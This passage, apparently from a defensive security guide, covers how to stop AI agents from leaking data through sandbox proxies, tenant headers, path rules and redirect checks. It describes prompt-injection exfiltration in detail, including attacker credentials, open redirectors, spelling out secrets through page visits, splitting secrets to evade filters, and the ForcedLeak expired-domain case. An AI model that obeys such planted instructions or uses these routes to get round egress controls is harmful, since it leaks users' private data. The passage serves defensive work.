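The top left cell covers ordinary work. The bottom right cell is the cloud-storage version of the Files API attack, in which the agent uses the attacker's credential to upload data to the attacker's bucket. Either condition stops this attack. AWS describes the same leak using the example of a developer who brings personal credentials onto the company's network.

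Only `aws:ResourceOrgID` blocks the case in the top right cell. In AWS's example, a developer creates a bucket in a personal AWS account and gives it a policy that accepts uploads from the developer's work credentials. An attacker could similarly create a bucket that accepts uploads from a victim's account and have the agent upload to it. Credential injection would make this easier, since the proxy would sign the upload for the agent.

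Only `aws:PrincipalOrgID` blocks the case in the bottom left cell, where a foreign identity acts on the company's own bucket. Data uploaded this way stays in the company's storage, so it leaks only if the attacker can also read the bucket from outside. An endpoint policy on the company's network can't prevent that outside access, but AWS provides a separate type of policy that applies to the resources themselves.

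AWS's sample endpoint policy requires both conditions, so it allows only the top left cell. It also blocks signed upload links from an attacker's account, which are hard for proxies to handle. AWS treats the identity that created the link as the caller, so the request fails the identity test even though the agent sent no key. A request with no credential also fails, because the policy requires the caller's organisation to be present and to match.

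Since AWS applies the policy itself, the company does not need to decrypt the traffic, but it must make sure the traffic goes through the endpoint. If a sandbox can also reach Amazon's public addresses, for example because *.amazonaws.com is on its host allowlist, the agent can send the upload that way and the endpoint policy will not apply. AWS notes that office networks need a private connection to its cloud, with matching routing and DNS settings, and that requests to another AWS region may bypass the controls unless the company blocks them.

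A company can cover part of this gap with a service control policy, which limits what its own identities may do. In the AWS example, the policy denies any action on a resource outside the company's organisation. It would stop the agent from using the user's credential to write to an attacker's bucket, even over the public internet. It has no effect on the attacker's identities, because they belong to another organisation.

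Google Cloud offers a header similar to the resource condition. The proxy sends `X-Goog-Allowed-Resources` with an encoded list of organisations, and Google Cloud allows or denies each request based on the organisation the caller is trying to reach. This covers both cells in the right-hand column. As with Anthropic's header, the proxy must override any value the client supplied.

### One organisation or one session

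Most tenant restrictions approve whole organisations, so they can't stop an attacker who has an account in the approved organisation. Suppose a contractor with a key to one of a company's Claude workspaces hides instructions in a shared document. A finance manager asks an agent to summarise the document, and the agent uploads a confidential forecast using the contractor's key. The key belongs to the company named in the tenant header, so Anthropic accepts the file. The contractor can then use the file from a workspace that the finance manager may not be able to see.

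Cowork's proxy passes only the session's own token, so it would refuse the contractor's key. It would also refuse a key the attacker had stolen from a colleague, although a tenant restriction would accept that key too.

Some services allow narrower rules. AWS has conditions for a single account or a branch of an organisation, and Microsoft's policies can select particular users and groups from an outside tenant. These rules reduce the number of accounts an attacker could use, but even a rule that names one person can't distinguish that person's current session from a key they created last year and accidentally published.

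An organisation-wide rule disrupts developers' work less, though. They can test a program with a second key from the same company without registering it, and a new or renewed key works immediately. The rule also stops the usual attack using instructions planted by outsiders, so it suits a company mainly worried about those attacks.

The two rules can be combined. Where the agent needs only one account, the sandbox's proxy can require the session credential and add the tenant header to the same request. If the attacker's key is somewhere the proxy doesn't check, the service may still detect that it belongs to another organisation. This requires a proxy that can identify both the session and the organisation behind each request. In Managed Agents, the proxy token that Pluto Security decoded contained identifiers for both, so Anthropic's proxy has the information it would need, although Pluto's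 tests do not show whether the proxy uses it this way.

### What tenant restrictions cost

Any control that depends on a header requires TLS interception, which can cause certificate problems. Anthropic, GitHub and Google expect the proxy to decrypt requests to their main hosts. Microsoft's sign-in header requires less decryption because the proxy only has to decrypt traffic to the sign-in hosts, but for the same reason it doesn't catch copied tokens. ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps pin their certificates, so administrators have to add the proxy's certificate to each app's accepted list and distribute the change to every device.

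Many customers can't use these controls. Anthropic limits its header to Enterprise plans and to organisations on the Console, its platform for developers. OpenAI's header is for ChatGPT Enterprise. GitHub requires a company to use managed accounts, which the company creates and controls, so a business whose programmers use their own GitHub accounts can't use its control. Microsoft requires one of its paid Entra ID plans. Someone running an agent at home will usually have none of these.

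Work with other companies requires exceptions, which is partly why Anthropic and GitHub accept long lists of organisations. But data can go to any organisation on the list. If an attacker has an account at any of 500 permitted organisations, that account's key will work.

Exceptions can also become unsafe later. If a company permits uploads to a partner's bucket by name alone and the partner deletes the bucket, someone else can create one with the same name. AWS therefore recommends tying the exception to the partner's account number as well. AWS's own services also need exceptions. SageMaker, its machine-learning product, keeps ready-made models in Amazon-owned buckets, which a strict resource rule would block. AWS's version of Linux, which downloads updates without any credential, needs one too. AWS's sample exception for it permits only downloads from the buckets that hold the updates.

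A strict rule can also break ordinary browsing. Many websites keep their images and other files in public Google Cloud buckets, and according to Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions*, an employee could not load them under the strict setting. Google offers an alternative that allows reading from any bucket but restricts everything else. This would suit an agent that needs to read the web but has no reason to write to other people's storage.

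Programmers who contribute to open-source projects from personal accounts need an exemption from GitHub's header. GitHub suggests giving them a separate network where the proxy does not add the header. For an agent, the equivalent would be a separate sandbox. An attacker's GitHub token would also work there, so the operator should keep the company's private files out of it.

Many services offer no tenant restriction. npm's registry and PyPI are on most coding agents' allowlists, but neither is among the six services Cloudflare lists a header for. A company can block an attacker's Claude key with one line in its proxy's configuration, but if an agent uses an attacker's token to publish a document to npm, the sandbox's own proxy has to stop it.

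## What do rules on paths, methods and repositories add?

A proxy can stop an agent from publishing to npm without knowing whose token the agent is using, because installing and publishing use different HTTP methods. npm installs a package by sending GET requests to registry.npmjs.org for the package's description and files, and publishes one by sending a PUT request with the package in the body. A rule that allows only GET on that host blocks publishing from every account, including the user's own.

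Such a rule combines a host, a method and a path pattern, in which an asterisk usually stands for any text. The rule can also name a repository or another object if that name appears in the path. In an example from *Credential Injection* by Isorun, a company that rents out sandboxes, the proxy forwards POST requests to the address for model replies but refuses DELETE requests to administrative addresses. These rules also cover a leak that account rules miss, in which an agent uses the user's own credential to copy private code into a public repository.

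### A policy for a coding agent

Suppose an agent has to fix the login page of an online shop. The code is in a private GitHub repository, acme/shop, and the agent should put its changes on a separate branch, agent/fix-login. It may also fetch any public repository, open a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes) in acme/shop, and install npm packages. The proxy refuses everything else.

Git's web requests make it easy to distinguish fetching from pushing. The sample policy in NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* lists the paths they use. Both operations begin with a GET request to a path ending in `info/refs`, which returns the repository's branches. Git then sends a POST request to `git-upload-pack` to fetch or `git-receive-pack` to push. The names describe what the server does, so an agent downloading code uses `git-upload-pack`.

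| Task | Host | Method and path | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the shop's code | github.com | GET `/acme/shop.git/info/refs`, POST `/acme/shop.git/git-upload-pack` | The proxy adds the session credential |
| Push the fix | github.com | GET `/acme/shop.git/info/refs`, POST `/acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack` | The proxy adds the session credential and allows changes only to agent/fix-login |
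| Fetch public code | github.com | GET `/*/*/info/refs`, POST `/*/*/git-upload-pack` | The proxy removes any credential |
| Open a pull request | api.github.com | POST `/repos/acme/shop/pulls` | The proxy adds the session credential |
| Install packages | registry.npmjs.org | GET, any path | The proxy removes any credential |

The path of a push does not contain the branch name, so the proxy has to read it from the body. The body starts with a short list of changes, each giving a branch's old version, new version and full name, such as `refs/heads/agent/fix-login`. The proxy does not need to unpack the compressed files that follow. It can also detect when a push would delete a branch, because the new version is then all zeros.

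The path does not show whether a repository is public either. The proxy could look this up, but it is simpler to send the request without the credential, since GitHub gives anonymous callers only public code. The pattern for public code also matches acme/shop, so the order of the rules can matter. In Microsoft's Azure sandboxes, for example, the first matching rule applies, so the rules for acme/shop would have to come first.

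According to simedw, V7's proxy can block writes to private repositories while allowing reads from public ones. This protects a client's code from unwanted changes, but blocking writes to public repositories is more important for preventing leaks. The shop policy does this by allowing pushes to only one repository.

An agent may also have more than one way to make the same change. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a user asks Claude Code to push a script to GitHub, and the log shows the proxy refusing a PUT request to api.github.com. Such a request can write a file to a repository without git. The branch, if specified, is in the request body. An operator who restricted git pushes to one branch but allowed every API request for the repository would leave the other branches open to changes through the API.

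NVIDIA's finished policy allows every API request for the chosen repository and lets git push to any of its branches. With the broad token that the tutorial uses, an agent could probably invite an attacker's account to a private repository, and the attacker could then read all of it. The tutorial is meant to get a first push working, so an operator should narrow its policy before using it with confidential code.

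NVIDIA ties each group of rules in the same file to particular programs. The group for Python and its installers allows access to github.com and api.github.com with no limits on method or path, so a Python script written by the agent seems able to reach repositories that the rules for git would block. If a host appears in several groups, the operator has to check those groups together.

### What the main products enforce

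Few products could enforce the whole shop policy. The table shows what each product's documented rules can test besides the host.

| Product | Method | Path | Repository and branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web, for GitHub | Fixed by Anthropic | Fixed by Anthropic | Repositories attached to the session, any branch |
| OpenAI Codex in the cloud | Optional limit to reading methods on all hosts | No | No |
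| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | No | Yes | Repository only, if its name is in the path |
| Microsoft Foundry, sample policy | No | No | No |
| Azure sandboxes | Yes | Yes | Repository only, if its name is in the path |

Claude Code on the web runs Anthropic's coding agent in Anthropic's cloud and sends its GitHub traffic through a dedicated proxy. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, git could push only to the session's current branch, much as in the shop policy. By late November, Anthropic had dropped that limit. One likely reason is that ordinary tasks often involve several branches. The proxy still rejects pushes that delete a branch or change anything other than a branch, such as a tag (a fixed label for one version).

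Anthropic now tells customers to restrict branches with GitHub's own protection rules. But the proxy replaces the agent's credential with the user's real GitHub token, so GitHub can't easily apply a stricter rule to the agent than to the user. Code Storage, another service that hosts git repositories, attaches branch limits to individual access tokens, so an operator can give each task its own limits without changing the user's access.

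As in Claude Tag, requests to GitHub's API work only for repositories attached to the session. The proxy also blocks archive downloads of public repositories that aren't attached, although the agent can usually still fetch their individual files from another host. These limits apply to the session, not to the user's account. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that cloud sessions can access any repository visible to the connected GitHub account. To keep a repository out of all sessions, a company therefore has to restrict the account's access to it on GitHub.

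OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that runs in the cloud, has no internet access by default once setup is complete. Customers who turn it on can limit it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that programs normally use for reading. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which hidden instructions in a bug report make Codex send its latest code change to an outside site with a POST request. The method limit would block that request even if the site were on the allowlist.

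But the limit applies to every host in the environment, so it can't block publishing to npm while allowing a push to GitHub. It probably also stops git from fetching code over HTTPS, because fetching uses a POST request. For Codex on a user's own computer, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a proxy with rules for domains but not for methods. Both the proxy and network access were off by default in mid-2026.

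The firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can allow either a domain and its subdomains or a full web address and everything below that path. A company could use a full address to allow one project on its package server and exclude the others. But the rule does not specify a method, so an agent that can download packages from that address may also be able to upload them.

GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that an organisation's administrators could set one allowlist for all repositories and stop repository administrators from adding to it. By default, repository administrators still make these choices. GitHub warns that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts with its command-line tool, not setup steps or MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools), and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

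Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building and hosting agents. Imam (2026) introduced Foundry's outbound policies in September, in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, as a preview not intended for production. Imam's example is an agent that checks invoices and needs two APIs, with rules that match only host names. On 18 November Microsoft added that companies can also check these network settings with Azure Policy, its service for checking cloud settings against company rules.

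Azure sandboxes, a separate Microsoft product, can filter requests by method and path, as Microsoft's *Control egress* explains. A rule can also pass the decision to a program that the customer runs, and Microsoft's *Make dynamic egress decisions with a webhook* shows a setting that denies the request if that program fails. The program could check whether a repository is public, for example, which a path pattern can't do. With that setting, the customer has to keep the program running for the agent to make those requests.

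### Data in the address

Rules that limit HTTP methods rely on the convention that a GET request only reads data. But a GET request still sends its URL to the server, and an agent can put the user's data in that URL, for example as the name of a nonexistent package.

Whether an attacker can read the data depends on the host. npm's operator would receive the request for the invented package, but another npm customer normally would not see it. A cloud storage service is riskier because it may give customers a log of every request to their own buckets. If the allowlist includes an attacker's bucket, the attacker can read the data in that log. Some web forms also accept submissions in the URL of a GET request, so the request can store data even though GET is meant for reading.

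The proxy can limit the length of addresses and remove any parts of them that ordinary installation does not need. For npm, it could allow only the exact packages listed in the project's lockfile. The proxy would need a copy of the lockfile from before the session, because otherwise the agent could add names to it. This would mostly prevent the agent from using invented names, but the agent also couldn't try a new package until someone approved it.

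### When the proxy and the server read a path differently

The same path can be written in several ways in a web address. Two dots can mean the folder above, and `%2F` can stand for a slash. If a rule allows everything under `/repos/acme/shop/`, a request could begin with that path and then use dots to move up to another repository. A proxy that checks only the start of the path would allow the request, and a server that interprets the dots might then act on the other repository.

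To prevent this, the proxy should interpret the path before checking it and forward exactly the version it checked. It should refuse any path it can't interpret with certainty. The simpler rule of refusing every encoded slash would break npm, which uses one in the address of any package that belongs to an organisation. For example, npm requests @acme/buttons as `@acme%2fbuttons`.

Simple patterns can also match the wrong names. The pattern `/acme*` covers the company's repositories, but also those of an account called acme-tools, which an attacker could register. Other patterns are too narrow. GitHub accepts repository addresses with or without `.git` at the end, but NVIDIA's git rules cover only the version with it, so an agent that used the shorter address would get an error.

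An error like that is inconvenient but safe. Rules that list forbidden paths are riskier, because a missed spelling lets the request through. GitHub ignores capitalization in repository names, so a case-sensitive rule that blocks `/acme/payroll` would not block `/Acme/Payroll`. The shop policy avoids this problem by listing only what the agent may do.

### One path for every operation

Path rules don't help much with GraphQL, a type of interface in which a program describes the data or change it wants in the request body. On GitHub, every GraphQL request is a POST to the same address, whether it reads an issue or deletes a branch.

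Anthropic's proxy refuses all requests to GitHub's GraphQL address, whichever token they carry. This rule is easy to enforce, but it breaks `gh pr` and `gh issue`, the usual commands for pull requests and issues in GitHub's command-line tool. Claude has to call the older REST interface instead, which has a separate path for each kind of object. Claude cannot use features that exist only in GraphQL, such as the current version of GitHub's project boards.

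NVIDIA's proxy reads the request body instead. The tutorial's policy allows all read-only GraphQL requests, as well as requests to create or update an issue or add a comment. But these rules do not name a repository, and GitHub identifies the target of a comment by an ID in the body. The agent could therefore post private code as a comment on a public issue in someone else's repository. To prevent this, the proxy would have to find out which repository each ID belongs to.

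The policy's GraphQL and REST rules also conflict. The GraphQL rules forbid deleting a branch, but the REST rules allow every method on the repository's paths, including the DELETE request that deletes a branch. An operator who restricts an action has to restrict it in every interface the service offers.

### Paths inside a tunnel

None of these checks works on HTTPS traffic that the proxy only tunnels. According to Permit's *HTTP Egress Proxy*, an HTTPS request in the product's default tunnelling mode can match only a rule that covers all methods and names no path. If an administrator writes a narrower rule but forgets to turn on interception, the proxy refuses the request. The agent's task may fail, but the administrator is not misled into thinking the path rule is working.

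Other products also require interception. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* offers path filtering only with SSL Bump, Squid's name for TLS interception. Azure sandboxes require full traffic inspection, because the partial setting does not support rules that deny requests. Full inspection also blocks all traffic except web requests and Azure's own DNS. A policy like the shop's therefore has all the certificate problems of interception, and it also has to block git over SSH.

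### Keeping the rules working

Each rule depends on details of a service that the operator doesn't control. OpenAI warns that even finding the right domains can take trial and error, and rules on methods and paths require much more detail. For example, many repositories keep large files in Git LFS, an extension that uses a different path and often a different host. Under the shop policy, the agent could fetch such a repository's code but not its large files. During installation, npm normally sends a POST request to check packages for known vulnerabilities. The shop policy blocks that request, so the installation should succeed but the user wouldn't be warned about them.

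Later changes can cause the same problems. A company may rename a repository, or a new version of a tool may use GraphQL for a task it previously did through REST. An allowlist then blocks legitimate work until someone updates it. A denylist can fail unnoticed if a service adds a new path for an action the operator meant to block.

Anthropic maintains the GitHub rules for its own cloud sessions, so customers don't have to, but they must accept Anthropic's choices, including the refusal of GraphQL and the later removal of the branch limit. Operators who write their own rules can limit the work by using detailed ones only on hosts where an agent can write data that others could read. On a host that only serves downloads, a rule on the method is usually enough.

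### Logging before blocking

Operators can find many missing rules before the gaps interrupt anyone's work. Foundry's policies have an Audit mode, which records requests the policy would refuse but lets them through, and an Enforced mode, which blocks them. Imam recommends starting with Audit in a test environment, running the agent on typical tasks, reviewing the recorded calls and adding the missing rules before turning on enforcement. Imam also suggests testing one request that should succeed and one that should fail, since a successful task alone doesn't show that the policy blocks anything.

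The log must record the fields that the rules match on. Azure sandboxes record the host, method and path of both allowed and denied requests, so an operator can write a narrow rule from an entry. A log of host names alone would show that an agent used GitHub but not whether it fetched or pushed code.

Products without an audit mode can still make refusals easier to fix. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. NVIDIA's tutorial enforces the policy from the start. When a push fails, the log shows why, and the rules are then updated while the sandbox is running. Enforcing from the start interrupts the agent more often than auditing first, but it never lets an unapproved request through.

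An audit period leaves the sandbox open to the leaks that the policy is meant to stop, so the operator should use test data and credentials that give access to nothing valuable. The log will also miss rare tasks, such as a yearly software release, which may fail once enforcement begins. Some of the recorded requests may come from an attack. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a coding agent writes new rules from the refusals in the log, and the user then checks that they grant only the expected access. Without that check, the agent could turn an attempted push to an attacker's repository into a rule that allows such pushes.

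The operator can start enforcing the rules gradually. Blocking PUT requests to npm's registry is a low-risk place to start, because an agent that only installs packages doesn't need to send them. Rules for GitHub may need a longer trial, since agents use it in more ways.

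## What should happen when an allowed host sends a request elsewhere?

Rules on methods and paths cover the request an agent sends, but the server may reply with an HTTP redirect, which has a status code in the 300s and a Location header containing a new address. Many programs then request that address automatically. For example, when an agent downloads a tool from a GitHub release page, github.com redirects it to another host, where GitHub stores the file.

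A site's owner normally chooses where a redirect leads, but an open redirector is a page that forwards to any address written in the link. Sites use such pages to count clicks or to return people to where they were before signing in. If an allowed host has one, an attacker can use hidden instructions to give the agent a link that begins with the allowed host's name and contains the attacker's address, with the user's data attached.

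The security company Tenable used something close to an open redirector against ChatGPT. OpenAI ran a check called url_safe on every link in a chat, partly to stop ChatGPT from leaking data by loading images from an attacker's server. The check always allowed bing.com. Bing wraps the links in its search results in bing.com addresses that forward to the real sites, so Tenable could use wrapped links to its own sites to pass the check. Bing forwarded only to sites in its index, but an attacker can get a site indexed.

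### What the redirect carries with it

The status code determines how much of the original request goes to the new address. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022) defines the five relevant codes.

| Status code | What a program does with a POST request | Does the body go to the new address? |
|---|---|---|
| 301, 302 | May repeat the POST or change it to a GET, and browsers change it | Usually not |
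| 303 | Sends a GET | No |
| 307, 308 | Repeats the POST | Yes |

According to *307 Temporary Redirect Explained*, the 307 code exists because browsers commonly changed POST to GET after a 302. RFC 9110 says that a program that automatically follows a 307 "MUST NOT change the request method". Its text on 308 lacks this sentence, and a correction proposed in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* would add it. The omission looks like an oversight, since the older standard for 308 prohibited changing POST to GET.

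If an agent posts a document to an allowed host and the host replies with a 307, a program that follows the redirect sends the whole document to the new address. An attacker using an open redirector can get data out without a 307, because the agent can put the data in the link itself and a plain GET will deliver it.

A redirect can send an API key to the new address along with the request. Docker's *Fetch Tool* describes a tool that agents use to read web pages. When a redirect leads to another domain, the tool's underlying library removes only a few headers, including Authorization and Cookie. It would still forward a key in x-api-key, one of the two headers in which Anthropic's API accepts credentials. Docker's tool therefore removes every header the operator has configured whenever the host changes.

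Removing credentials during a redirect can break a legitimate connection. Zuplo, citing Anthropic's documentation, explains that if the registered address of a connector (a link between Claude and an outside service) redirects to a different host, Claude's hosted apps follow the redirect but lose the Authorization header, so the service appears to be broken. Registering the final address avoids the problem.

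### Who sends the next request

A redirect is a reply, so the program that receives it has to send the next request. If that program is a script in a sandbox with a forced proxy, as in Anthropic's cloud sessions for Cowork, the new request also goes through the proxy. A redirect to an attacker's server would fail there because the server isn't on the allowlist. The new host name is enough for this check, so the proxy doesn't have to detect the redirect or decrypt anything.

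This protection is weaker if both hosts are on the list. An allowed host could redirect an upload to an attacker's storage bucket that matches *.amazonaws.com, and a rule that checks only the host would allow both requests. To prevent this, the proxy has to decrypt the second request and apply its account and path rules to it.

A redirect can also bypass the proxy's rules when code inside the proxy follows it. Some proxies let customers write programs that fetch a page on the sandbox's behalf, and many HTTP libraries follow redirects by default. The redirected request would then start at the proxy and might never go through its rules. If the proxy had just added the user's real API key, the key could also go to the new host. Such a program should turn off automatic redirects and pass the redirect response back to the sandbox, which can then make a new request.

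Many agents also have a separate tool for reading web pages, which may run outside the sandbox. If this tool checks the first address against a list and then lets a library follow redirects, later addresses are not checked. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as one reason a list of trusted sites is not enough. Sending the tool's requests through the sandbox's proxy avoids the problem. When Pluto Security asked Cowork's WebFetch tool for a page on an unlisted host, the proxy blocked the request, so a redirect to that host should fail too.

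### When the service fetches the page

A proxy can't check a request that starts on someone else's servers. Many services offer server-side fetch, in which the caller names a web address and the service retrieves it. The sandbox contacts only the allowed host, and the service makes the second request from its own network.

Anthropic's *MCP connector* explains that a request to Anthropic's API can include the URL of an MCP server. Anthropic's servers then connect to that URL, and Claude can call the MCP server's tools. If code in the sandbox named an attacker's MCP server, Claude could send it text from the user's documents in a tool call.

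The session-token check that closed the Files API route would not stop data from leaving through Anthropic's servers this way, because the request would carry the user's own token and go to an approved host. This is why Anthropic also made Cowork's proxy block headers that enable server-side fetch. It hasn't named the headers, but a plausible example is the one callers must send to turn on the MCP connector, which names a trial version of the feature.

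A proxy that already decrypts the traffic can easily block a header, since it doesn't have to interpret the body. But the rule has to be kept up to date. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a header value that includes everything the previous one did, so a proxy that blocked only the old value would have let the new one through. Allowing only the values the agent needs is safer.

Some features need no special header. The examples in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* turn on web fetching with an entry in the request body. To prevent leaks, Anthropic lets Claude fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in a user's message, and limits each address to 250 characters. These limits make it hard for the model to build an address out of private data. They probably protect less against a script that calls the API directly, because the script also writes the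 user's message. A proxy could read the body and refuse requests that turn on the tool, or accept them only if they limit the tool to approved domains.

Even addresses that the model didn't write can leak data. An attacker's page can offer many links, and the attacker learns something from which one the agent opens. Willison (2026) described an attack that used Claude's web fetching to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

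Messaging services create a similar problem with link previews. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack fetches the page to show its title and picture. If an agent posts a link containing the user's data, the preview can send that data to the linked site before anyone clicks, according to PromptArmor. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. Willison (2024) describes a fix from Rehberger for programs that post to Slack, which can turn off previews for each message with two settings, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`. A compromised agent could leave those settings out, so the proxy or the program that posts for the agent should add them.

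Some products make server-side requests by design. Anthropic contacts a user's custom connectors from its own cloud, even when the user is using a desktop app, so a proxy on the user's computer doesn't handle that traffic. In cloud sessions, this keeps the connectors' tokens out of the sandbox. The user's company then has to control which connectors people can add, because it can't filter the connections afterwards.

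### Checking each address again

If the operator controls the next request, the most direct remedy is to check every redirect against the same rules as the first address. Docker's tool does this when the operator has set a list of allowed or blocked hosts, and it rejects a forbidden host before reading anything from it. It also blocks connections to private network addresses by default, so a redirect normally can't reach a company's internal systems.

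With hop-by-hop checking, the operator has to list every host that a normal download passes through. For example, Docker's sample list includes both github.com and the subdomains of githubusercontent.com, from which GitHub serves files. Package mirrors are harder to list because some download services redirect each user to a nearby server from a long and changing list. The operator can instead choose one mirror and configure the installer to use it directly.

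A stricter tool could refuse any redirect to a different host. This would stop an open redirector from sending data to an attacker's account on another allowed host, which checking the host name at each hop would miss. But it would also break GitHub release downloads and many sign-in flows. In OAuth, for example, a website redirects the user to a login host, which redirects back with a one-time code in the URL. Applied literally, the rule would even block a redirect from example.com to www.example.com.

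Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, observed that Claude Code's WebFetch tool follows redirects within a host but returns a description of any redirect to another host instead of following it. Claude has to make a new call to fetch the new address, and that call goes through the tool's checks again. Zyte reports that Anthropic's documentation describes the same behaviour.

The new call is useful only if something other than the agent reviews it, because an agent following an attacker's instructions will ask for the new address. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user gets a prompt. In auto mode, now the default in the terminal, the automatic reviewer usually decides. Approving the new host may also let commands send data there. According to Anthropic, a rule that allows WebFetch to use a domain normally also opens that domain to commands in Claude Code's sandbox. Outside the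 sandbox, WebFetch's rules don't restrict curl or wget.

Returning the redirect address to the agent works well for web research, where an extra call takes a few seconds. It doesn't work for an installer that needs a file and can't call on a model to follow the redirect. Redirects within one host also need care on shared services, since the new path may belong to another customer.

### Fetching only known addresses

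OpenAI's method checks the whole address instead of just the host. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically loads a page, OpenAI checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the address was public independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's data.

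This handles an open redirector well, because the crawler may have seen the redirector's page but not the link containing the user's secret. If the agent loads a known address without cookies or other private headers, a redirect from it shouldn't reveal much more, because the server has received nothing private to put in the new address.

For an unknown address, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI later described the system, which it calls Safe Url, as able to show the user the information that would be sent. This is a better prompt than naming only the host. But new pages, private documents and one-time download or sign-in links will be unknown to the crawler, and OpenAI warns that people can learn to click through frequent alerts.

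An agent can still leak data through its choice of which address to visit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how an attacker can assign a known page to each of the 36 letters and digits, then have the agent spell out a secret by visiting them. With N pages, each visit reveals up to log₂ N bits, which is about 5 bits for 36 pages and 10 bits for 1,000. A thousand pages could represent every three-digit number, so three visits would reveal a nine-digit social security number.

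Rehberger suggests caching each page for a few minutes or preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either measure makes it harder to spell out repeated characters. An attacker with more pages could get around it by using a separate set for each position, which would take 90 pages for nine digits. Rehberger calls OpenAI's method a significant improvement but notes that it has to be present everywhere. The earlier url_safe check was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

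The table compares how the four remedies treat some common requests. It assumes that the attacker's server is not on any list.

| Request | Check every hop | Refuse any change of host | Return the address to the agent | Load known addresses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub release download | Works if the storage host is listed | Fails | Needs a second call | Works if the release link is known and the tool follows its redirect |
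| Download from a changing set of mirrors | Works only for listed mirrors | Fails | Needs a second call, and an installer fails | Works if the first link is known and the tool follows its redirect |
| Sign-in through another host | Works if the login host is listed | Fails | Needs a new call at each change of host | Needs the user's approval |
| Open redirector with the user's data in the link | Refused | Refused | Depends on who reviews the second call | Refused, or the user gets a warning |

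For a coding sandbox, checking every hop at a forced proxy is usually the best choice, because installers keep working and the operator needs no index of the web. OpenAI's method fits a browsing agent better, because nobody can list in advance every host it might need.

### What the Silent Egress study tested

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a malicious web page could make an agent send out private data. The eBay researchers built the agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small model they ran locally. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page, and hidden instructions on the page told it to send a secret from its context to the attacker's server.

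The study placed the instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions were to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. Across 30 runs of each combination (480 in total), the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

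The 88% rate is not a good estimate for current products because the model was small, the secret was in plain view and the agent had almost no safety instructions. The rate was nearly the same for direct pages (88%) and redirected ones (89%). However, these redirects led the agent to the malicious page. They didn't carry the secret out through an approved host, so the comparison doesn't measure the danger of an open redirector.

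The researchers then tested several defences, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model to ignore instructions in web content reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%, while marking the content as untrusted had no effect. A domain allowlist blocked every attempt, as did what the paper calls "redirect detection".

Despite its name, this defence did not follow or check redirects. It blocked numerical addresses, domain endings such as .xyz, and paths containing words such as "collect" or "steal". The paper's sample attack had "collect" in its path, so the filter could have recognised it from that word alone. All the runs in this part of the study also used direct pages. The 100% block rate is therefore not evidence about hop-by-hop checking. An attacker could probably avoid the filter by renaming the path.

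Splitting the secret made leaks harder to spot in any single request. The first request contained sensitive data in 97% of runs when the agent sent the secret whole, but in only 26% when it sent pieces. The paper also reports 16% for the first three requests together, which can't be right under its own definition, because any run that leaks in its first request also leaks within its first three. The 26% figure matches the detailed results.

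The split attacks were less reliable. At least one request reached the attacker in 77% of those runs, including runs where only some of the pieces arrived, compared with 99% for the whole secret. Splitting helps an attacker get past a filter that looks for complete secrets, but not past a host allowlist, because each piece still needs an approved destination. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers could find such destinations through open redirectors on trusted sites, compromised legitimate domains, or abandoned subdomains they have taken over.

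## How can an expired or resold domain be caught on an allowlist?

A host allowlist identifies domains by name, so an entry stays the same when a domain changes owners. If the owner of an approved domain stops paying for it, someone else can buy it. Each entry grants capabilities, so the buyer gets whatever access the old owner had. The proxy will then pass the agent's requests to the buyer's server, with no redirect or foreign credential to reveal the attack.

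In July 2025, Noma Security demonstrated this on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Outsiders can add themselves to a company's Salesforce records as sales leads through a web form, and Noma hid instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the new lead, the agent also collected other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image. Loading the image would send the addresses to whoever ran its host.

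The list of hosts from which Salesforce's pages could load images still included my-salesforce-cms.com, which Salesforce had let expire. Noma bought the domain for $5, according to its report on the attack, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10.

Noma told Salesforce on 28 July, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* confirms that Salesforce regained control of the domain. Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce on 8 September, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* page lists two changes from that August that make Agentforce ask for confirmation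 before more of its actions, but it has no entry for the expired domain.

According to PromptArmor, Agentforce now removes any web address not on the trusted list from an agent's answer. This blocks an attacker's unlisted server, but a trusted domain that later expires would still pass. Customers also have more entries to maintain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption.

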